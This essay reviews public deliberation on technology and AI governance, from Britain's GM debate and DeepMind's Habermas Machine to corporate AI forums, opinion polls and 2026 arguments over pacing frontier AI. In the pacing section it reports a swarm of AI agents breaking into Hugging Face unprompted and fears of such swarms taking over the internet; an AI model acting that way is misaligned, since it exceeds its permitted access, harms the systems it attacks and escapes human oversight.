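| Questionnaire respondents | They chose to | 36,553 | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 86% were unhappy to eat GM food |
| Members of the ten groups | Organisers recruited them | 77 | More open-minded and keen to know more, but very cautious |
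| Survey respondents | Interviewers sought a representative sample | 1,363 | 36% opposed GM food |

The questionnaire percentages come from GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, and the last figure comes from FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The questions differed, so the gap between 54 and 36 per cent doesn't measure the bias exactly. In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (2005), Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues studied this self-selection more carefully by comparing equivalent answers from the two sources.

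The survey did not show that the other 64 per cent were in favour. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85 per cent of respondents thought that too little was known about long-term effects on health, while 56 per cent thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Many people evidently held both views. A self-selected questionnaire is good for collecting reasons and objections, but it cannot show how common they are. Politicians nevertheless treated its results as a measure of public opinion. John Whittingdale, speaking for the opposition in the House of Commons, said the debate had shown that 90 per cent of the public opposed growing GM crops commercially.

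The 77 recruits answered the questionnaire twice, and the organisers concluded that people became more hostile as they learned more. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) treated this as the main result. The deficit model predicts the opposite, but the evidence is weak. The group was small, and there was no control group to show how much opinion was changing anyway during a summer of heated publicity. The recruits also gave their second answers at the start of the second meeting, so any change came from the first meeting and two weeks of their own reading.

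The government kept control of the timetable and the money. It gave the board three extra months, but when an MP asked in July 2003 for the debate to continue into the autumn, a minister replied that the public could go on talking after it had formally ended (Hansard, 2003). The main results of the field trials came out that October, too late for participants to discuss them. According to a UK Parliament briefing, a House of Commons committee judged the debate worthwhile but "an opportunity missed", and partly blamed the limits the government had set.

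In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the government's decision (Hansard 2004). Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape by the methods tested in the trials. It would agree in principle to one kind of GM maize, provided farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and the companies did more research on weedkillers. Beckett based these choices on scientific advice about the trials. She also promised to introduce a binding code of practice to limit the mixing of GM and ordinary crops, and to consult on compensation, funded by the GM industry, for farmers who lost money.

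It is hard to find much uptake, meaning a traceable effect of the debate on these decisions. Beckett said the public wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labels, and her policy was consistent with that. But the code of practice followed the commission's advice, and she would probably have made the same choices about the three crops without the debate. Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow the maize, gave up its plans. It complained that the government's constraints had made the crop "economically non viable", as Times Higher Education (2004) reported. Most participants therefore got what they wanted, though possibly not because of the debate.

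When Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been, Beckett answered that the commission had wanted to explore the range of people's concerns and that nobody had intended a referendum. The debate did this reasonably well. It did less well at reaching people "whose voice has not yet been heard", one of the board's stated objectives, because most participants had chosen to take part. It also seems to have failed to win acceptance. According to Whittingdale, leaked minutes showed that ministers expected the public to dislike their decision.

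### Four objections and what design can do about them

Critics of deliberative forums worry that discussion will push people to extremes. This often happens when people who already agree talk only to one another, since each hears new arguments for the same side. A mixed membership, balanced evidence and a facilitator should all reduce the danger. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites studies in which members of structured forums learned more about the issue, moved towards moderate positions and felt less hostile to their opponents, and in some cases these changes lasted. Moving towards moderate positions is an improvement only if those positions are nearer the truth. The paper is also arguing for more deliberation, and other reviews are less positive. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the research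 on citizens' assemblies as mixed, with evidence that they can narrow or widen differences and lead to better or worse decisions.

Confident people may also do most of the talking. A lottery can give a cleaner and a barrister the same chance of a seat, but the barrister will have had more practice at arguing. In face-to-face groups, speaking time often varies greatly with status and gender. Facilitators can correct part of this by inviting people to speak in turn, and some online platforms limit how often anyone can post. Software may also help. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (2023), set in Afghanistan, discusses automated participants that manage the time and encourage people to join in. These measures do not make other members take hesitant speakers as seriously as fluent ones.

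It is harder to prevent organisers from steering a forum, because somebody has to write the question and pay for the meetings. The preparatory workshops for "GM Nation?" show that a sponsor can let the public help frame the debate, and the mixed board made it difficult for either side to control the materials. But neither the workshops nor the board could stop ministers from setting the end date. An independent organiser can protect what happens inside a forum, but usually can't protect its remit or how the sponsor responds to it.

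Members may also agree too easily. People who have spent four weekends together want to produce a result, and may accept a vague sentence that hides a dispute. Publishing votes and minority reports makes this less likely. Deliberative polls and multicriteria mapping avoid the problem because they don't ask participants to agree.

### The Habermas Machine

Better design doesn't solve the problem of scale. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses what Fishkin calls a trilemma between equality, mass participation and deliberation. An election gives everyone an equal vote, but many voters have hardly considered the issues. A citizens' assembly provides equality and deliberation, but only for perhaps a hundred people. Deliberation with wide participation can also be very slow. American doctors, patients and officials took 20 years to rework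 the rules for allocating donated kidneys, though the result was widely praised.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to make part of this work faster. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system uses two language models and usually works with a group of about five people:

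1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. The other model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, using what that person wrote.
4. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and finds the winners.
5. Participants rank the winning drafts themselves and write criticisms of the favourite.
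6. The system uses the criticisms to produce a new set of drafts, and the participants vote again.

The participants never talk to one another. The system works like a mediator who visits each side in a separate room, so participants don't face the pressure of an audience, but they can't get to know each other.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on more than 5,000 people in Britain. In one experiment, each of 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, and members preferred the system's 56 per cent of the time. The system's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for success, so the result doesn't show that the system would do better than a professional mediator.

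It also seemed to treat minorities fairly. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 29 per cent. After the criticisms, its weight rose to about 36 per cent.

The most informative experiment measured changes of opinion. The researchers defined agreement in a group as the larger side's share minus the smaller side's. If four people out of five support a proposal and one opposes it, agreement is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average after people used the system. It did not change in a comparison group of 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, so reading other people's views was not enough to bring people together.

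The effect is real but modest, with agreement rising by 8 points on average. When one person in a group of five changes sides, turning a 3–2 split into 4–1, agreement rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one out of every five groups. Opinions also converged when groups preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be the mediation method rather than anything special about AI.

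The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen by a specialist organisation through a stratified lottery. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements from the machine had caused the changes. But the assembly lacked the briefings and expert witnesses of a normal one, and the system cannot check facts. If everyone in a group believed the same false claim about prisons, the system could include it in a well-written group statement.

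Critics object to the system's aim as well as its method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around producing consensus, so a system that searches for the most agreeable statement may work against what he valued. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is possible for a group of five, but the system's designers worry that for a thousand people it would be short and bland, and that nobody could check whether the system had invented some of the opinions. They suggest dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages so that people can inspect every step.

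### AI representatives

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write and vote, but some researchers have built AI agents that take part on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and joins discussions while the user is away.

The agents tended to express similar opinions. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that the agents were partly expressing the language model's views in place of their users'. Users could correct their agents at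 any time, but only 8 of 91 did. A government that counted such agents as participants could report that thousands of people had taken part when it had mostly heard the views of one language model.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to compare three ways of deciding how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. People gave an average satisfaction score of 7.6 out of 10 to joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an AI agent, and 6.1 to telling a single AI system their views and letting it decide. They rated the first two about equally fair. The other members of the discussion were all AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how sending an agent compares with joining a discussion among people.

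In almost 6,000 further discussions between agents representing invented people, an agent had more influence on the result if it was told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Its influence also depended on which language model it used. The old problem of unequal voices could therefore return, favouring people who know how to instruct an agent or can pay for a better one. Organisers could give every agent the same model and a word limit, but Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested how well such rules work.

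Agents are easier to defend as a supplement, for the many decisions in which people would otherwise have no say. Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help people find information, express themselves and understand one another. Much of a forum's value comes from members changing their minds, and people who send an agent to the discussion have little chance to do that.

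### The consent of those who lose

Some people lose even in a good forum, and a decision is more likely to last if they accept it as fair. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told each participant that every decision had gone against their vote.

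Some participants first saw a chart of where other people stood, based on interviews that an AI system had conducted. They could click on a person and hear a recording of them describing the experiences behind their views. These participants trusted the decision more than people who saw only the result, and better understood how the group had reached it. Both effects were large, at more than 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Their willingness to abide by the decision also rose, but this effect was smaller and less certain. They seem to have accepted losing without being persuaded, since their support for the policies themselves hardly changed.

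This is encouraging for anyone who wants a divided public to accept its decisions, but the decisions in the study weren't real. The researchers had fixed every result in advance and chosen which people appeared on each chart to match it. Supporters and opponents of the $30 wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. In a later interview, one participant who had not seen the chart said that the process seemed "rigged".

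The researchers had a good reason for the deception, since they needed everyone to lose. But the experiment shows that a persuasive display can raise trust in a vote that nobody counted. A government with a purely instrumental reason for holding a forum could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. Participants can protect themselves only if someone independent of the sponsor can check who took part, what they said and how they voted.

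## What public deliberations on AI have found and changed

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, which Malkin and Alnemr review in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024). Governments have also held forums on AI.

These exercises differ most in what participants could change. Some dealt with how a chatbot behaves, some with the rules for a type of product, and others with public policy. Organisers have rarely asked the public whether anyone should build a system at all.

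### Writing principles for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles chosen mostly by its staff. It wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list.

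The recruits broadly resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people who were unfamiliar with AI chatbots. Participants used Polis, a website where people can submit short statements and vote on those of others. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They did not talk to one another, so the exercise was closer to a survey that respondents help write than to a citizens' assembly.

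The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, then had to decide which of the rest had enough support. Polis sorts people who vote alike into groups, and here it found two. The organisers favoured statements that did well in both groups, using a score that multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100, and they vote on two invented statements:

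| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should never discuss religion" | 90% agree | 10% agree | 82% agree | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| "The AI should admit when it is unsure" | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

The statement about being unsure wins, although fewer people agree with it. Choosing statements this way stops a large group from writing all the rules, but it also removes most of the questions on which people disagree. Participants split, for example, over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, so neither view became a principle. *The urban right to AI* (2026) credits the project with bringing out tensions between values. Those tensions did appear in the votes, but the finished constitution mostly omits them.

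Anthropic's researchers then reworded the surviving statements as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, a statement that the AI should be balanced would become an instruction to choose the more balanced answer. During training, the model writes pairs of answers, an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and the model becomes more likely to give answers of that kind. A short list of principles can shape a very large number of answers this way because nobody has to rate each one.

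About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model using the public's constitution and one using Anthropic's were equally good at language and mathematics, and about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. When users raised a contentious topic, it tended to recast it in a positive way instead of refusing to answer.

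The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public's values made the model less biased, because the two constitutions also differed in wording, and the company's researchers wrote the final text of both.

Anthropic adopted one principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document that its staff had written, after asking outside experts for comments. The public's effect on Claude was therefore traceable but small, and the company had no obligation to consult the public again.

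In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting democratic input. In August 2025 it reported a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to difficult requests. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it changed some passages and explained why it had rejected or postponed other changes. Participants did not discuss their rankings with each other, but the survey left a clearer record of how their input was used than most forums do.

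### Rules for chatbots and agents

Meta has mostly used Fishkin's deliberative polls. Its Community Forum on Generative AI, held in October 2023, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford ran it with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which uses data from this forum and two others, reports that polling firms recruited the participants and that the organisers randomly assigned them to online rooms of about 5 to 12 people.

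Participants in the 2023 forum considered how chatbots should give advice and how much they should resemble people. Majorities found it acceptable for a chatbot to remember earlier conversations or behave like a person, as long as users knew about it. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, also found that views converged between participants who had used AI chatbots and those who had not.

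Later deliberations took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people took part and around 1,000 others answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. The participants were representative only by gender, so the results are a poor guide to what each country as a whole would think.

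In November 2025 the Stanford lab held what it called the first Industry-Wide Forum, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The forum was about AI agents, which can act for a user, for example by booking a trip or moving money. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part in this deliberative poll. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing material for balance.

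Participants favoured using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them from the user's location or language.

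These findings are more useful to a designer than a simple yes or no because they include conditions that a product could meet. They are also convenient for the sponsors. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that the forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will sell agents. A participant could ask for an approval button, but one who thought agents should stay out of banking altogether would have found it harder to get that view into the results.

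The forum's effect on products is hard to find. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. In its account, updated four months after the forum, Meta calls public consultation "an important step" but names no resulting product change. Some changes may have been too recent or too commercially sensitive to announce. The companies still valued the method enough to continue, and more planned to join a second forum in 2026.

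The Collective Intelligence Project put similar questions to a wider public in its Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations with people in many countries. The organisation's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that it devoted the sixth round to agents and linked that round to the Industry-Wide Forum. The organisation acknowledges that such exercises have had little power so far. In *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, it wrote that oversight of AI exists in principle "but usable leverage remains limited".

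### Advising governments

A forum that advises a government could in theory achieve more than one that advises Meta, because a government can pass laws that bind every company. The largest recent example is in California. The state tried out its Engaged California programme after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, when residents' comments led to 19 recommendations on recovery. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened the programme to the whole state and chose AI as the subject.

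The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), set out two phases of a public deliberation on AI at work. First, anyone could sign up, describe their experience of AI at work and suggest what the government should do. A smaller group that reflected the state's workforce would then discuss the ideas live. A lottery selected this group only from people who had volunteered. Over 2,700 people took part in total, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*.

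The report came out in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the most support were accountability for AI companies when they cause harm, protection from the effects of AI's demand for resources, and rules about where and how people can use AI safely. Individual participants suggested tests for bias before companies release a model and more openness about data centres.

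The state had asked mainly about work, but none of these themes is mainly about jobs. Participants seem to have widened the question, which the open first phase allowed. If the forum had kept strictly to retraining, they might never have raised data centres.

As with "GM Nation?", people chose to take part, so the report cannot show how common these views are among California's 39 million residents. A Carnegie Endowment survey of 1,601 adults (2025) had already found broadly similar views. Majorities wanted safety to come before innovation, and Californians thought the government should make companies test their most advanced systems. This agreement makes it less likely that the volunteers were very unusual, but it also raises the question of what the deliberation added. A supporter argued in the Miami Herald that deliberation tests people's views against real trade-offs, such as whether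 to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining. That is a good reason to hold live discussions, but legislators can't learn from a list of popular themes how participants resolved those trade-offs.

It is too early to judge the report's effect. In *California wants to hear from you*, the California Office of Data and Innovation promised that the programme was "not just another comment box that disappears into the void". Newsom's office said that the recommendations would help guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53. But the legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, before anyone answered the questionnaire, so that law is not evidence that the state acted on the recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will be free to ignore the report.

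AB 2103, a bill in the California Legislature, would require the Office of Data and Innovation to report every year on each deliberation, including what happened to the previous year's recommendations. It would also bar outside funders from helping to choose topics or taking part in the discussions.

Belgium's citizens' panel on AI shows why follow-up matters. Belgium convened the panel while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty people, chosen by lottery, met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April 2024. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart observed this panel and a similar one that the European Commission had held on virtual worlds.

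They accuse both of "citizenwashing", which means appearing to act for the public without seriously considering its views. They argue that the organisers framed the technology in ways that suited existing policy and large technology companies. Members learned about AI partly through demonstrations that resembled a trade show. The panels' conclusions then largely matched what the EU was already doing, including investing more in the technology and promoting partnerships between governments and business.

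Petit and Oleart accept that a panel can agree with official policy for good reasons. They object that companies had already lobbied heavily over the policy, so the agreement gave it a democratic appearance it had not earned. The objection is plausible, but observing two panels cannot show what members would have concluded if the organisers had framed the issue differently. It would help to know whether members heard from a witness who opposed further investment, and how they responded.

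The timetable is stronger evidence that the panel had little power over the AI Act, the most important AI law in Europe. EU negotiators had agreed on the text in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, and the European Parliament approved it before the panel's second weekend. The panel could still comment on later policy.

Petit and Oleart also take a broader worry from the philosopher Cristina Lafont. A few dozen people chosen by lottery get to study a subject, and everyone else is expected to trust conclusions they had no part in reaching. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," Lafont wrote. Trade unions, parties and campaign groups can mobilise many more people, but organisers often keep them out to protect the discussion from political pressure. A panel with no organised group behind it is also easier for a minister to ignore.

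### Whether to build a system at all

None of these exercises gave participants a chance to stop a company from building a model. A sponsor that has invested billions of dollars in AI has little reason to pay for a forum that might recommend abandoning it. Governments have had limited legal powers to stop such a project, so they might have been unable to act on that recommendation. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026), which would come closer to addressing whether a model should be built than any of these exercises did.

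Cities provide better precedents, because a city can decide not to buy a system. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents on public participation in three American cases. These are a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate; Project Green Light, a network of cameras through which Detroit's police watch businesses; and Oakland's law on community control of police surveillance.

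The study argues that public agencies turn what people tell them into meeting counts, coded comments and compliance reports, so an official can show that the public took part even if the agency changed nothing in response. Sometimes the agency makes the important choices earlier, when it decides what to buy. *The urban right to AI* likewise argues that cities should involve the public from commissioning and procurement onward instead of waiting for feedback on a finished system.

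Oakland only partly fits this pattern. City departments there need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, and a public commission examines each proposal first, so people can object while the council can still refuse. According to the study, Oakland's partial success "does not falsify the structural argument", but that argument is hard to test if a counterexample doesn't count against it. Oakland is more useful as evidence that residents have more influence when a law ties their participation to a pending decision. The SPICE panel had influence over the balloon test for much the same reason.

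Oakland's council can refuse to buy a camera because it controls its own budget. Refusing to let a company train a frontier model is very different, because the decision to train rests with the company and affects people who have no vote in it.

### What polls show and forums don't

Pollsters have come closer than forums to asking whether AI development should continue. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five American polls from 2026. The share of people who thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 per cent:

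| Pollster | Month | Sample | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC | September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News | January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
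| CBS News/YouGov | September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% |

Quinnipiac and CBS polled within about a week of each other and both asked what companies should do, but their results are 22 points apart. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so most of it must have another cause, and the most likely is the wording. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and included the condition that companies should wait until the systems' safety could be evaluated. CBS asked about the speed of research and development, with no condition. The share who wanted companies to stop altogether was 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll and 12 per cent in CBS's.

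The polls show that worry about the pace of AI is widespread and crosses party lines. Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that gave figures by party, but in three of those most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. It would be wrong to average the five results and conclude that 65 per cent of Americans want a slowdown. Someone may also think AI is moving too fast but not want companies to slow down, for fear that China will get ahead.

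Polls can also show how much people care about an issue compared with others. In September 2026 a new group founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. Half said AI was moving too fast, a slightly smaller share than in the other polls. But respondents ranked AI last among 13 issues. The low ranking is more credible because the group had an interest in finding that the public wanted a say. A forum could not have found this ranking, because it pays people to spend hours on a subject they might otherwise never think about.

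An earlier survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 possible harms. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more severe than researchers did, and more of them wanted slower development. Yet both groups ranked the kinds of harm in a similar order, judging a collapse of civilisation less likely than economic or ethical harms but much worse. Only about 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of researchers wanted technology companies to manage the risks. The researchers' answers call for some caution, because only 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 invited took part.

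A deliberative forum can explore the reasoning behind such answers. Someone who tells Quinnipiac that companies should slow down doesn't have to say who would evaluate safety, what result would be good enough, or whether the answer would change if other countries carried on, but in a forum other participants can ask. The 2025 forum on agents found that people's caution about medical and financial tasks depended partly on safeguards, which a question about whether AI is moving too fast would not have revealed.

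The best design combines the two methods. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which regulates systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Comparing the participants with the control groups shows what the discussion changed. The drawback of this design is its small sample. If half of the 52 Coloradans supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so the state's legislators would learn more about their constituents from an ordinary poll.

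### Legitimacy without control

Critics say that company forums make companies look accountable while letting them keep all their power. Claudia Chwalisz, who leads DemocracyNext, made this case in a speech summarised in the organisation's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. She welcomed the experiments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but described three limits. The companies choose the agenda, so important questions are often missing. The public's advice is not binding. The methods also fall short of established standards, for example when organisers work only online or exclude people who know little about AI.

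*Participatory AI* (2025) describes a review that used Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" to rank AI projects by how much power people gained. Most of the projects informed or consulted people, which put them on the lower rungs, and few shared control. *The urban right to AI* adds that an organisation can accept the suggestions it likes while keeping ownership and control of the agenda.

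The sponsors reply that consultation is worth having even if it isn't binding. Meta argues that companies need to better understand what people expect as agents take on more tasks. The Behavioural Insights Team, which Meta paid to run its forums, says they are feasible, allow well-informed discussion and produce recommendations a company can act on. Companies can also point to the academics who check the briefing material. And some decisions depend on information that a company can't easily show to a thousand participants, as Anthis and colleagues note in their case for AI representatives. A vote by people who hadn't seen the evidence about a security flaw, for instance, would be a poor way to decide how to fix it.

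The record of uptake helps to judge between them:

| Exercise | Sponsor | What people could influence | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic | Model behaviour | An experimental model and one new principle for Claude |
| Survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | OpenAI | Model behaviour | Changes to some passages |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Six companies | Product rules | No product change that Meta names |
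| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian government | Public policy | None on the AI Act, which negotiators had already agreed |
| Engaged California, 2026 | State government | Public policy | A promise to use the report |

The critics are right that the companies kept control. Each could reject whatever it heard, and the changes it accepted required little sacrifice. None is known to have delayed a release or lost a company a customer. But the strongest evidence that sponsors acted on public input also comes from companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI could rewrite a document within months without asking a legislature. Neither government can yet show as much, and accountability to voters alone does not make a public sponsor act on what it hears.

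The claim that forums lend companies legitimacy is harder to prove. Nobody seems to have measured whether people trust Meta more after hearing that it consulted 503 members of the public. This is plausible, because Fulay and colleagues found that showing people others' views raised their trust in a decision the researchers had fixed in advance. But most people have probably never heard of these forums. Legislators and journalists are the more likely audience, and a company can present a forum to them as evidence that it already listens to the public and needs less regulation.

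A company could answer the charge without giving the public a veto. It could let an independent body choose the question and promise beforehand to respond to every recommendation. OpenAI took a step in this direction by explaining the changes it declined, though it had set the questions itself. The promise would be easy to make if the forum only discussed how an agent should ask for approval, and much harder if participants could recommend that the company not release the agent. A company's willingness to accept that question would be better evidence of its motives than the number of people it consulted.

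## Who should decide the pace of frontier AI

Companies have not used their forums to ask the public how fast AI should advance, but in 2026 the people who build it began to argue about this openly. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the means to slow development. In September several chief executives backed some form of slowdown. President Donald Trump rejected the idea, and by early December members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

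### Who would set the limit

The frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress deliberately, which they said the world lacks (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the 1,224 people who had signed the letter by then wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace immediately. The signatories wrote that "society at large" might need to buy time, but did not say who would decide when to do so.

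Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted frontier AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to attack it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

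Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

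Leaders at OpenAI agreed at least in part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing within hours of the first essay. Days earlier, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist had written that no company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals the two companies published in June. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a model, whereas Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

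Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. His three steps give the public that time but no role in setting the pace. Limiting every company's speed could also benefit one that is already ahead, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect itself from competitors. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals were received coolly outside the company.

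Trump's reason for refusing was that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix quotes him. In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he describes himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. According to Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), he also threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow development.

Yet his officials were already delaying particular models. Fortune reports that export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page pact. The accord calls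 for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. A White House task force later gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Austin argues that the Accord lets the administration approve the self-regulation it likes while keeping the option of using antitrust law against a coordinated slowdown. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended the signing, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories the next morning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were meanwhile setting up their own standards body. It was modelled on the one that American stockbrokers run but, unlike that one, would have no public regulator overseeing it.

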